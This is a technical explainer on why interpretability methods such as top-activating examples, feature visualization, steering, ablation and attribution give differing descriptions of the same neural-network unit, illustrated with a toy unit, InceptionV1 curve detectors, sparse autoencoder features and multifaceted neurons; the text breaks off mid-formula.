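# When Interpretability Methods Disagree About the Same Unit in a Neural Network

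## What each method measures about a unit

Neural networks are the programs behind modern language models and image classifiers. Engineers train a network by adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until its outputs are good. The result is a long chain of arithmetic that nobody designed step by step. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of that arithmetic do.

Much interpretability research examines one internal component of a network at a time, called a *unit*, and asks what it does. The unit may be a neuron, a channel (one detector that an image network applies at every position in a picture), an attention head (a component that carries information from one word of a text to another), or one of the learned features described below. A unit's *activation* is the number it produces for a given input. Neuroscientists were already working this way in the 1950s.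 Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune recount in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) how Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat different images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at a particular orientation.

Researchers have four main ways to describe what a unit in an artificial network does. They can search a dataset for the inputs that activate the unit most, synthesize an input that activates it even more, change the unit's value and watch the output, or trace the causes and effects of an activation. These methods often produce different descriptions of the same unit. Sometimes a method has failed, but the methods also measure different quantities, so they can disagree even when all of them work.

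### The input side and the output side

A unit sits in the middle of a network's computation. On the input side, a function f maps an input x, such as a picture or a passage of text, to the unit's activation, z = f(x). On the output side, a function g maps z and x to the network's output. In a language model, that output is a list of scores, one for each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The function g depends on x as well as z because the rest of the network is processing the same input, so a change in z may affect the output on one input and not on another.

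A description of f need not describe g. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but promotes the concept of war in the model's output. The two are related, since English uses phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war" for business competition, but someone who had seen only one of them would have given the feature a misleading name.

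### Neurons, superposition and SAE features

The simplest unit is a neuron. It multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum u through a fixed nonlinear function, often max(0, u), which turns negative sums into zero. The network applies that function to each neuron separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) usually reserves the word "neuron" for places where the network's structure creates this tendency. A language model's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its results, lacks that structure, so it makes more sense to describe the stream in terms of directions (particular mixtures of its numbers) than neurons.

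A neuron that represents only one concept is easy to interpret. Some neurons in image networks come close to this, but such neurons seem to be rare in language models. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, as two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with each other. Neighboring directions in the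 pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also produces a reading of about 0.31 for each of its neighbors. A nonlinearity can filter out such small false readings, and they seldom add up because rare features seldom occur together.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) points out that language models must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, as well as abstract concepts, in a space of at most a few thousand dimensions. Many neurons therefore respond to several things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) traced a case in the image classifier InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron for cars, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no car neuron and spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

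A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to recover the underlying directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by Anthropic. The SAE's encoder takes h, the list of numbers in that layer, and gives each feature i an activation zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · h + cᵢ), where eᵢ is a learned direction and cᵢ is a learned constant. The decoder then rebuilds h as a constant plus the sum of all the zᵢdᵢ, where dᵢ is a second learned direction. Each feature's eᵢ therefore determines when it is active, while its dᵢ determines what it contributes to the rebuilt layer, and the two directions can differ. Training minimizes the squared error of the rebuilt h plus a penalty on the total activation, which pushes most of the zᵢ to zero. The largest SAE had about 34 million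 features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The features left up to 35% of the variance in h unexplained.

SAE features are usually easier to describe than neurons. For 82% of the features that Templeton and colleagues checked, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. When they read random samples of 50 features and 50 neurons, the neurons typically activated in several unrelated contexts. Neurons can still be useful to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could account for how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects. About 200 neurons were nearly enough, and with a good attribution method the neurons did as well as SAE features. The two findings are compatible because the second concerns how few units are needed to account for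 a task, not how easily a person can describe each one.

### What the four methods compute

*Top-activating examples* sample f on one dataset. A program runs the model over the dataset, records z for every input and sorts the inputs by z. Templeton and colleagues show examples from the top 20 texts. For image units, the top nine pictures are a common choice, according to Nguyen and colleagues' 2019 survey. A person or a language model then writes a short *label* based on the examples. The method can only find what the dataset contains, and it usually covers only the top of the ranking. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of one feature were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, but that weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. The ranking also does not show which part of an example activated the unit, such as the bird or the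 branch in a picture of a bird on a branch.

*Optimization* does not use the dataset. Starting from random noise, a program computes how z would change with each pixel, adjusts the pixels to raise z, and repeats. The goal is to find the input x that maximizes f(x) − R(x), where the regularizer R penalizes unnatural images. Without a regularizer, the result is usually unrecognizable noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017) makes the main argument for the method, which is that it separates the things that cause an activation from things that merely tend to accompany them. A branch should appear in the optimized image only if branches raise z or the regularizer favors them. The result is a single peak of f, which may be far from any input the network will ever receive.

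Neither of these methods measures how a unit affects the model's output. Templeton and colleagues, for example, found a feature that was active on a misspelled variable name in Python code, on similar bugs in C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid function arguments, but not on the same misspelling in ordinary English. They concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, but noted that this evidence showed only that the feature activates in response to bugs. They then changed the feature's value to test whether it also controls the model's behavior. Forcing it to three times its maximum made the model produce a false error message for a correct program. When they forced it strongly negative, the model responded to a faulty program with the result the program would have given without the bug.

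Forcing a value in this way is *steering*, and it tests g at whatever value the researcher chooses. Templeton and colleagues replace the activation with a multiple of the feature's own maximum, whereas Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, add a multiple of the largest activation that any feature has on the current prompt. Steering strengths from different papers are therefore hard to compare. The values are often extreme. Making Claude 3 Sonnet identify itself as the Golden Gate Bridge took ten times the maximum, which tests g at an activation the unit never reached in the dataset. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) makes a related point about experiments that transplant activity along a learned direction from one run of a model to another. Success shows what the direction can make the network do, but finding out what the network does by itself requires a comparison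 in which the researcher transplants the whole state of the layer.

*Ablation* tests g under conditions closer to the network's normal operation, by removing the unit's contribution on a real input and recording what changes. Zero ablation sets z to 0. Mean ablation sets z to its average over a dataset, which keeps the network nearer to its usual range because some units are almost never at zero.

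*Attribution* estimates contributions on one particular input, and it can run in either direction. Upstream, it divides an activation among its causes. One widely used method is integrated gradients, from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It moves gradually from a blank baseline to the actual input, averages the slope of the response to each part of the input along the way, and multiplies that average by how far the part moved. The original method explains a network's prediction, but the same calculation works for a unit's activation. Downstream, attribution estimates how much an activation added to the output. Templeton and colleagues multiply a feature's activation by the slope of a token's score in the feature's direction, which gives a straight-line estimate of how the score would change if they switched the feature off. The estimate takes little computation, while ablation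 needs a new run of the model for every feature at every position. In their case studies, the estimates and the ablation effects had a correlation of 0.8. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cover both directions, linking each feature to its causes and its effects. All the links are computed for one fixed prompt with the network's nonlinear steps frozen.

The most active features on a prompt are not always the ones that contribute most to the answer. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a sentence in which John says he wants to be alone, and asked which features made "sad" more likely than "happy" as a description of his feelings. The top two features by attribution, and also by ablation, concerned the need to be alone and sadness. The feature for the need to be alone also had the highest average activation, excluding features for the start of the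 text, but the next two were for the "be" in "want to be" and the word "alone".

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts these kinds of evidence using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung is observing that A goes with B, the middle rung is changing A and seeing B change, and the highest concerns what would have happened on this very input under a change that nobody made. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on a higher one. If a label correctly predicts which new texts will activate a feature, that is evidence of association, even when the label's wording suggests that the feature causes something. If an ablation changes the model's answers, it supports a claim about that ablation on those prompts, which is weaker than the claim that the unit is *the* mechanism. Optimization fits the ladder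 a little awkwardly because it intervenes on the input. It can support a causal claim about what raises z, but not about how z affects the rest of the network.

### A toy unit

A made-up unit small enough to check by hand shows how far apart correct answers can be. Let

z = max(0, 2a + b + 5s − 0.5)

where a, b and s are three patterns, each with a strength between 0 (absent) and 1 (fully present). In the dataset, a occurs alone in 1% of inputs and b occurs alone in 20%. The remaining 79% contain neither, and s never occurs. On the output side, z adds 1 point per unit of activation to the score of a token W. It also feeds a later neuron, max(0, z − 4), which adds 3 points per unit to the score of another token, V.

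| Input | Share of dataset | z | Share of total activation | Added to W | Added to V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a alone | 1% | 1.5 | 13% | 1.5 | 0 |
| b alone | 20% | 0.5 | 87% | 0.5 | 0 |
| neither | 79% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| a, b and s together | never | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | 10.5 |
| neither, with z steered to 10 | – | 10 | – | 10 | 18 |

In a dataset of 10,000 inputs, the 100 highest activations all come from inputs with a. A researcher who reads the top 20, or even the top 100, will label the unit "a". But 2,000 of the 2,100 inputs that activate the unit contain b, and b accounts for 1,000 of the unit's total activation of 1,150. A random sample of active inputs would mostly contain inputs with b.

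The optimizer turns on all three patterns and reaches 7.5. Most of that comes from s, which supplies 5 of the 8 points before the subtraction but does not appear in the dataset. A regularizer with a heavy enough penalty on s would remove it. The optimizer would then return a and b together, a combination that reaches 2.5 and is also absent from the dataset.

Upstream attribution is computed separately for each input. Integrated gradients from a blank baseline assign the unit's full activation to the pattern present, which is 0.5 for an input with b and 1.5 for an input with a. Multiplying slope by input would instead give 1 for b and 2 for a, because it leaves out the threshold of 0.5 that each pattern must exceed before the unit responds.

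Downstream, zero ablation lowers W's score by 1.5 on inputs with a and by 0.5 on inputs with b, and never affects V. Mean ablation, which sets z to its average of 0.115, has nearly the same effects, but slightly raises W on the 79% of inputs where the unit was silent. Steering to z = 10 on a silent input adds 10 to W and 18 to V, so a researcher who only steers would conclude that the unit mainly promotes V. On the dataset, the unit has no effect on V, because z never passes 1.5 and the later neuron activates only when z exceeds 4. The same threshold can make attribution and ablation disagree. At z = 10 the slope for V is 3, so a straight-line estimate of the unit's contribution is 30, but removing the unit lowers V by 18.

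All of these results are correct. Among the inputs in the dataset, the unit responds most strongly to a, but most of its activity comes from b. The input s would excite it more than either. The unit promotes W in normal use, and it could promote V. Errors arise when someone mistakes one of these statements for another, for instance by reporting the steering result as what the unit does in practice. How much s and V matter depends on where the model will run. An attacker who can type s into a prompt can drive the unit to at least 4.5, and V then starts to rise, although nothing in the dataset showed that this could happen.

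### Why descriptions of one unit differ

When methods disagree about a unit in a real network, nobody has a formula for what the unit does. The disagreement has four main possible explanations, and more than one can be true at once.

The disagreement may be a *method artifact*, a result of the method or its settings that does not reflect what the unit does on normal inputs. Steering the toy unit to 10 produces an artifact if the question is about normal use. Labels can also produce artifacts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes an SAE feature with the automatic label "references to coffee". Its activation and steering effects both followed the token "coff", whatever word that token began. The two measurements agreed, and only the label was wrong. Joshi and colleagues note that automatic labels can score well even on random structure, which is a good reason to use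 a *matched control*, the same test run on other units or directions of similar size and frequency.

The unit may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. For example, some dog neurons in InceptionV1 also carry part of the car signal. When a unit is polysemantic, different methods, or one method on different data, pick out different things it responds to.

A unit may also be *multifaceted*, responding to one concept that has several different appearances. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) gives the example of a grocery-store unit, which has to recognize both rows of produce and a storefront. Olah and colleagues count polysemantic units as a special case of multifaceted ones, but keeping the terms separate is more useful because a multifaceted unit, unlike a polysemantic one, has an accurate short label.

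Finally, what activates a unit may differ from what it does to the output, as with the feature that is active on business competition and promotes output about war. In that case, a label based on inputs and a label based on outputs can both be right, and more examples of either kind will not make them agree.

Whether the toy unit is multifaceted or polysemantic depends on a judgment about whether patterns a and b belong together. The unit is multifaceted if a is the word "physician" and b is the word "doctor", but polysemantic if a is a chess opening and b is a semicolon. Its activations and its push toward W are identical in both cases, so we can't choose between the terms from these numbers alone.

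## A curve-detecting neuron on which the methods agree

InceptionV1 has a family of ten neurons in an early layer, 3b, that respond to curves, each at its own orientation. They respond most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels. Nick Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI expected to need a week to understand the family but spent months on it. They published their results in 2020, using neuron 379 of the layer (written 3b:379) as their main example.

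They picked curves partly because researchers disagreed about whether neurons in image networks detect meaningful things at all. Almost everyone accepted that the first layers detect edges, but many doubted reports of neurons for eyes or heads. Curves are more complex than edges and simpler than eyes or heads. They are also easy to draw in artificial images, and layer 3b is close enough to the pixels that a researcher can follow every connection back to the image.

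### Three claims about one neuron

"This neuron detects curves" can mean several things, and Cammarata's team separated them.

| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causality | Curves themselves activate the neuron, not something that tends to appear alongside them | Optimized images, upstream attribution |
| Generality | The neuron responds to many kinds of curve, whatever their color, brightness or texture | Synthetic curves |
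| Purity | The neuron has no meaningful second function | Images sampled at all levels of activation and labeled by hand, with attribution |

A neuron can satisfy one claim and fail another. A clock detector would be active on many curves, but it would fail causality. A neuron that responds to both curves and cat fur would satisfy causality but fail purity. The team also made a fourth claim, that the ten neurons together cover all orientations, which is about the family rather than any single neuron.

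### The experiments

The team first synthesized images to activate the neurons as strongly as possible. Every run produced curves, even with a diversity term, which rewards a batch of optimized images for differing from one another. This method should have revealed any other stimulus that activated 3b:379 about as strongly as curves, but it could have missed one that activated the neuron only a third as strongly. The images also contained small lines perpendicular to the curve, which nobody had predicted. The team found this "combing" in several models but could not determine why it occurs.

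An optimized image is an extreme case, so the researchers also looked at photographs from ImageNet, the dataset used to train InceptionV1. They sampled image patches across the whole range of activation, including patches for which the neuron's weighted sum u was negative and its output therefore zero. The patches with the highest activations contained curves like the one in the optimized image. Patches with weakly positive values of u contained curves that were too flat or slightly off in orientation. Those with values near zero mostly contained straight lines or had no arcs. The patches with the most negative values contained curves turned more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's best orientation.

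Someone who knows the activations may see curves because they expect to. To avoid this, Cammarata drew a fixed number of patches from each band of activation and labeled them by hand, more than 800 in total, without seeing the activations. He sorted them into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves (more than 45 degrees off) and unrelated images. When the team compared his labels with the activations, the categories separated cleanly, and strong activations went with curves.

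Even so, this is only a correlation. Many of the patches that activate 3b:379 most strongly contain clocks, and someone who saw only these patches could reasonably label it a clock neuron. The ranking does not show whether the rim, the numerals or the hands produced the activation.

Upstream attribution can show this, and it is unusually simple here. Because u is a weighted sum, unit i in the previous layer, 3a, contributes wᵢaᵢ at a given position, its weight times its activation, and the contributions add up to u apart from the constant. (This calculation leaves out one small intermediate step in the network, which has its own nonlinearity.) The team then synthesized an image from these contributions to show what the contributing units had detected. For the clocks, that was the curve of the rim, so they were in the ranking because of their clean round edges.

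To test the effect of orientation, the team rotated photographs that activated one curve neuron. The neuron's response fell smoothly on both sides of its best angle, and as it fell, the neuron for the next orientation became active. This is hard to explain if the neurons detect particular objects, because rotating a photograph doesn't change which objects are in it.

Photographs do not come with a measured radius or angle, so the team also drew their own curves, a method borrowed from visual neuroscience. The best of these simple drawings activated curve neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset, and had about the same orientation and curvature as the optimized images. Changing the color or filling in the shape made little difference. This result is the main support for generality. Straight edges produced a partial response in a narrow band of orientations, which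 makes sense if an edge is a curve of infinite radius. The neurons also responded to angles when one side lined up with the tangent of the neuron's curve, and the response grew as the team rounded the corner into an arc.

For some of the same drawings, a barely visible change in orientation or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" describes the neuron's overall behavior well, but it therefore does not predict the exact activation on a particular image. Someone who searched for exceptions would probably find many.

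### Rebuilding the neuron by hand

The experiments so far mostly leave out how the network between the pixels and the neuron works. The weights show how the neuron gets its result. Olah and colleagues looked at the five-by-five grid of weights that connects an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, so the later neuron is excited wherever the early detector finds a matching piece of curve along it. The weights from early detectors of the opposite orientation are negative along the same curve. The pattern rotates from one member of the family to the next.

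If this account is right, a person should be able to write the weights without copying them from the trained network. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) did this in *Curve Circuits*. Their artificial network builds lines from simple edge filters, and curves from lines and smaller curves. According to Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program fills in the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. The artificial neurons responded to synthetic curves of many radii and orientations approximately as the learned neurons do, but they were less robust to changes in color and texture.

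*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) treats this resemblance as confirmation that the researchers had correctly identified how the circuit is organized. That seems right for the main mechanism, because the rebuilt circuit shows that the described algorithm is enough to produce the neuron's response to curves. The rebuilt circuit is much weaker evidence for purity, because it leaves out many small weights in the trained neuron whose role nobody has explained, so it can't show that they do nothing.

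Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors in three other image networks, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve features built from line features in vision transformers, which have a very different architecture. In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained a network in which half the neurons had to come in 16 rotated copies. It classified images very poorly, but it learned a family of curve detectors. These findings make it less likely that the family containing 3b:379 is a peculiarity of one training run, though they don't bear directly on that neuron.

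The methods agree mostly about the input side, the function f. Evidence about how the neuron affects the rest of the network comes largely from reading weights. Later units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature take input from the curve detectors as expected. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in interpretability, also reports a replacement test in which inserting the hand-written neurons into the model mostly recovered its original performance. The test covered the whole set of curve neurons, so it doesn't show how much 3b:379 contributes by itself.

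### The weak activations

The cleanest evidence comes from strong activations, which are rare. Neuron 3b:379 is active in about 11% of cases, usually only weakly. When it is active, its activations roughly follow an exponential distribution, so each equal increase in activation cuts the number of cases by about the same factor. Strong activations are too rare to see on a plot of how often each level occurs.

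Counting cases also magnifies labeling errors. If 1,100 of 10,000 patches activate the neuron and their activations follow an exponential distribution, about 55 exceed three times the average active value. A labeler who wrongly marks 1% of the 8,900 silent patches as curves would add 89 apparent misses, more than the 55 strongly activating patches. Cammarata's team declined to report precision (the share of activations that are correct) and recall (the share of curves that the neuron catches) for this reason. Most of the images labeled as curves fell in the weak or silent range, and the team could not tell how many were real misses.

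Their alternative was to weight each case by its activation. If p(z) is the frequency of activation z, that level contributes z · p(z) to the neuron's average. Silent cases then count for nothing, and a case at 300 counts ten times as much as a case at 30. If the active cases follow an exponential distribution with average m, those above a level t make up e^(−t/m) of the active cases but (1 + t/m)e^(−t/m) of the total activation. Cases above three times the average are therefore 5% of the active cases and 20% of the activation, so weighting gives strong activations more importance, but weaker ones still supply most of the total.

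By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of 3b:379's output. The team considered the measure conservative because some later steps in the network keep only the highest activation in a neighborhood. It is still approximate, because it assumes that an activation's effect is proportional to its size. If later neurons do not respond to small inputs, as with the second neuron in the toy example, weak activations matter less than their share of the output suggests.

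The remaining 45% is the weakest point in the case for purity. Some of it is probably curves that the labeler, Cammarata, missed. After hundreds of images he began to see afterimages of curves and could no longer trust his eye on faint ones. When the team looked at the attributions for patches he had not labeled as curves, many contained subtle curves. This check is not fully independent, because the attribution images are drawn from what excites units in layer 3a, and the units that feed a curve detector mostly detect lines and smaller curves. Some curve-like marks would therefore appear whatever was in the photograph. A matched control would help, such as the same images drawn for a neuron that fires about as often but does not detect curves.

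Edges, angles and other shapes that resemble curves probably make up another part of the 45%. The neuron responds partially to synthetic drawings of these shapes, and the weights show that this is because an edge matches some of the pieces the neuron adds up. It would be a mistake to count these responses as a second function, since they result from the way the neuron detects curves.

The remainder could be noise or a real secondary function. Olah and colleagues concede that the evidence does not rule out curve detectors responding, in rare cases, to a different stimulus. A *common* second function is hard to reconcile with the results, because the diversity term, the blind labels and the inspection of the weights would all have had to miss it. So the claim that 3b:379 is mainly a curve detector is very well supported, while the claim that it is only a curve detector goes somewhat beyond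 the evidence. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but it would matter to someone who wanted to guarantee that the neuron responds to nothing else.

### The missing curve detectors

The fourth claim, that the family covers every orientation, is less well supported. Cammarata's own plots showed two large gaps and some smaller ones between the neurons' preferred orientations. The team noted that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different orientations, help fill these gaps.

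Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on the early layers of the same network and tested the features with the same kind of synthetic curves. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to curves at orientations for which no neuron existed. The double-curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the SAE. When she trained SAEs with a stronger sparsity penalty, the third feature's maximum activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose, which is consistent with her suspicion. She describes the work as a very early report based on examples, so it does not show how often neurons split in this way.

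The description of 3b:379 still holds, but the list of what the layer represents changes. The network represents some curves only through combinations of neurons, so a researcher who studied every neuron separately would have missed them, even if the methods agreed on every neuron. Agreement between methods shows that a description fits the unit, but it can't show that the researcher picked the right unit.

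The SAE features may not be the right units either. Orientation is continuous, and an SAE has to cover it with separate directions. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs kept lowering their training loss by dividing the circle into more and narrower arcs, and could use dozens of features on a single circle. This stopped early when the points also varied in their distance from the center. The paper leaves open how often SAEs divide continuous structures this way in real networks. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that, in practice, SAEs often break a continuous structure into features that each respond to a small part of it.

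*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026) provides a direct test for curves in InceptionV1. It used a variant of the SAE that switches whole groups of directions on and off together. One group of 16 directions was active for curves at every orientation. As a synthetic curve turned through 360 degrees, the group's contribution traced a closed loop. A single cycle per turn accounted for 59% of the variation, and cycles repeating every 180 and 120 degrees accounted for another 18% and 12%. To check that the method had not created these faster cycles, the team fed the same group a signal containing only the single cycle and a matched amount of noise. Each faster cycle then accounted for about 0.04% of the variation.

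Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and the SAE features are both fragmented views of one continuous structure, and that the number of separate SAE features is an artifact of the SAE. The evidence for a shared structure is good, though a method designed to find groups will tend to produce descriptions in terms of groups. There is also a case for treating neurons as units, because each has its own nonlinearity and its own weights into the next layer. Layer 3b has ten curve detectors if the unit is a neuron, more if it is an SAE feature, and perhaps only one if it is a group of directions. The experiments on 3b:379 could not have settled which count to use, because researchers had chosen the neuron as the unit before running them.

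## Image neurons with several kinds of preferred picture

Every optimization run on neuron 3b:379 produced curves, so even one image would have described it fairly well. But many units deeper in image networks each respond to things that look nothing alike, so a single optimized image can be badly misleading. Repeating the search from a different random image rarely helps, because it usually ends at the same picture, according to earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues.

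### The grocery-store neuron

Their main example, from 2016, is the output neuron for the class "grocery store" in a version of AlexNet, which has one output neuron for each of 1,000 ImageNet classes. Older methods tended to draw a jumble for such a neuron, with fragments at different scales and colors that did not fit together. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that nothing told the search which appearance to draw, so different parts of the image drifted toward different ones. They therefore gave each search a starting picture:

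1. Run the network on all the training images in the class, about 1,300, and record the 4,096 activations in its second-to-last layer for each image.
2. Compress each list of 4,096 numbers to 50 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the images vary most.
3. Arrange the images on a plane with t-SNE, a method that puts similar items close together.
4. Divide the plane into k clusters with k-means, which groups points around k centers. The team used k = 10.
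5. For each cluster, average the 15 images nearest its center, pixel by pixel.
6. Start the usual optimization from that average instead of from noise.

The search still maximizes the same activation, but from a new starting point. For the grocery-store neuron, it produced separate pictures of produce in rows, a scene with a cashier, and a storefront viewed from the parking lot. The network classified two of the produce pictures as "custard apple" and "fig", with "grocery store" second. These labels make some sense, because many training photographs in the grocery-store class show little except rows of apples or artichokes.

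The method can't count a neuron's facets. K-means returns ten clusters whether the class has two appearances or thirty, and Nguyen and colleagues leave the true number an open question. A search also may not end at a picture like the one it started from. Searches that began with a stuffed bell pepper ended with a whole one. Stuffing may have little effect on the neuron's activation, or whole peppers may be so much more common that the search moves toward them. In a hidden layer (one between the input and the output), searches from a white photocopier and from a truck both ended at a yellow dog. So when a cluster of photographs has no matching optimized image, it isn't clear whether the neuron is insensitive to what is special about the cluster or the search moved away from it.

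The grocery-store neuron is easy to call multifaceted because people had put storefronts and produce under one label, and training pushed the neuron to respond to both. Hidden neurons have no labels assigned by people, so the team clustered the 1,000 images, out of 50,000, that activated each neuron most. In hand-picked examples, neurons in the first two layers had no noticeable facets. From the third layer on, the facets differed in rotation, pose and color, and in later layers they differed in the objects themselves.

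Visualizing one neuron two layers before the output produced something like a cross between a scuba diver and a turtle. The 15 images that activated it most also included whales and sharks. Nguyen and colleagues proposed the label "something underwater", but they could not tell whether the neuron detects that broad category or their clustering had failed to separate four narrower ones. Neither of the two attribution methods they tried on similar neurons settled the question.

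### A reward for differing images

*Feature Visualization* describes a way to get variety without clustering any photographs. The program optimizes several images together and adds a diversity term, C, to the activations it is maximizing:

Gₐ[i, j] = Σ Aₐ[x, y, i] · Aₐ[x, y, j], summed over all positions (x, y)

C = − Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} (vec(Gₐ) · vec(G_b)) / (‖vec(Gₐ)‖ ‖vec(G_b)‖)

Here a and b are two images in the batch, and Aₐ[x, y, i] is the activation of channel i at position (x, y) when the network processes image a. The Gram matrix Gₐ records how strongly each pair of channels is active in the same places, but not where those places are. The vector vec(Gₐ) contains all the entries of Gₐ, and the program computes the cosine of the angle between the two images' vectors. The cosine is 1 if the vectors are proportional and 0 if they are orthogonal. The term has a minus sign so that it penalizes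 similarity.

Suppose a layer has one channel for fur and one for metal. If two images each have ten patches of fur, but in different places, they have the same Gram matrix, with 10 in the fur–fur entry and 0 elsewhere. Their cosine is 1, and because the sum counts every pair twice, the penalty is 2 points. If one image has ten patches of metal instead, the cosine and the penalty are both 0. Moving the same texture around therefore does not reduce the penalty. The formula comes from artistic style transfer, in which software repaints a photograph in the style of another picture.

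The article applies this to several channels of InceptionV1. For mixed4a:143 (channel 143 of layer mixed4a), ordinary optimization produced an image with eyes and downward-curving edges, which looked like the top of a dog's head. With the diversity term, some images had no eyes and one had edges that curved upward, but all of them showed fur. Photographs that activated the channel supported the idea that it responds to fur, including one of a spoon with a color and texture similar to dog fur. The spoon photograph is especially good evidence because it shows no dog's head and the optimizer did not produce it.

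For mixed5a:9, the diversity term produced several kinds of ball. For mixed4e:55, it produced cats, foxes and cars.

It is important to check these results against photographs, because the term demands variety even from a unit that responds to only one thing. It can add irrelevant details, such as eyes, or make the images differ in unnatural ways. The pictures for mixed5a:9, for example, did not cleanly separate soccer balls from golf or tennis balls. The term can also miss a facet that activates the unit only weakly, since drawing it would cost more activation than the variety is worth. Clustering photographs often gives more natural groups, but it only covers what the dataset contains. (Whether the network processes optimized images in the way it processes photographs is a separate problem.)

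### One concept or several

The extra images change each channel's description differently. For mixed4a:143, the broader label "fur texture" replaces a narrow one because it covers all the images. The description of the ball channel has to list several appearances, though they can all be called balls. mixed4e:55 responds to cats, foxes and car bodies, which no ordinary word covers, so it is the usual example of a polysemantic unit.

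For the toy unit, the numbers alone were not enough to decide which term applied. With a real image unit, a researcher can also test whether a single visual pattern explains all the responses. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) conclude that the channel mixed4e:55 responds to cats or cars, rather than to a shape shared by cat eyes and car headlights, which look somewhat alike. The optimized images support this conclusion because they include a complete cat head with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car.

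That conclusion seems right, but the test gives the same result for the grocery-store neuron, which responds to either rows of oranges or a storefront. Those also have no obvious pattern in common. The test can separate a unit with one pattern, such as mixed4a:143, from a unit with several, but it doesn't show whether the several patterns amount to one concept.

Whether a neuron counts as having one meaning or several depends on the categories researchers choose. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a neuron that responds to airplanes and airports, in images and in text, and counts it as having a single meaning. It counts another neuron, which responds to donuts and carrots, as polysemantic. Someone who groups donuts and carrots as food could reasonably call the second neuron multifaceted, and someone who separates vehicles from buildings could say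 the first has two meanings.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a polysemantic neuron as one that responds to concepts that appear unrelated "from a human perspective". The review also allows for concepts that are coherent and reusable inside a network but have no natural human description. If such concepts exist, some neurons that people call polysemantic may respond to a single concept that nobody has named. "Something underwater" would be a mild case, since English has a phrase for it.

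### Photographs, drawings and words

Goh and colleagues found units with even less similar facets in CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match internet images with their captions. CLIP has separate networks for images and text. The neurons described here are all in the image network, so a "word" means a picture of a word.

Neuron 244, in the last convolutional layer of one version of CLIP, responds to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to the written word "spider". By comparison, an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to faces in photographs does not respond much to drawings of faces or to text. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a human neuron with a range similar to Neuron 244's. It responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

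These neurons also respond to loosely related things, and which ones a researcher finds depends on the level of activation examined. The team labeled more than 400 images for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", without knowing how much each image had activated it. The images with the strongest activations showed flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to depend mostly on the ethnicity of the people shown. A label based on top-activating examples would have missed this dependence on ethnicity, which is important to anyone checking the model for bias.

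To draw the facets of such a neuron separately, Goh and colleagues developed *faceted feature visualization*. A researcher chooses a theme, such as faces or text, and collects images of it. The next step is to train a linear probe (a classifier that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the products) on an earlier layer, so that it can tell these images from ordinary ones. The program then looks for the image x that maximizes

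f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

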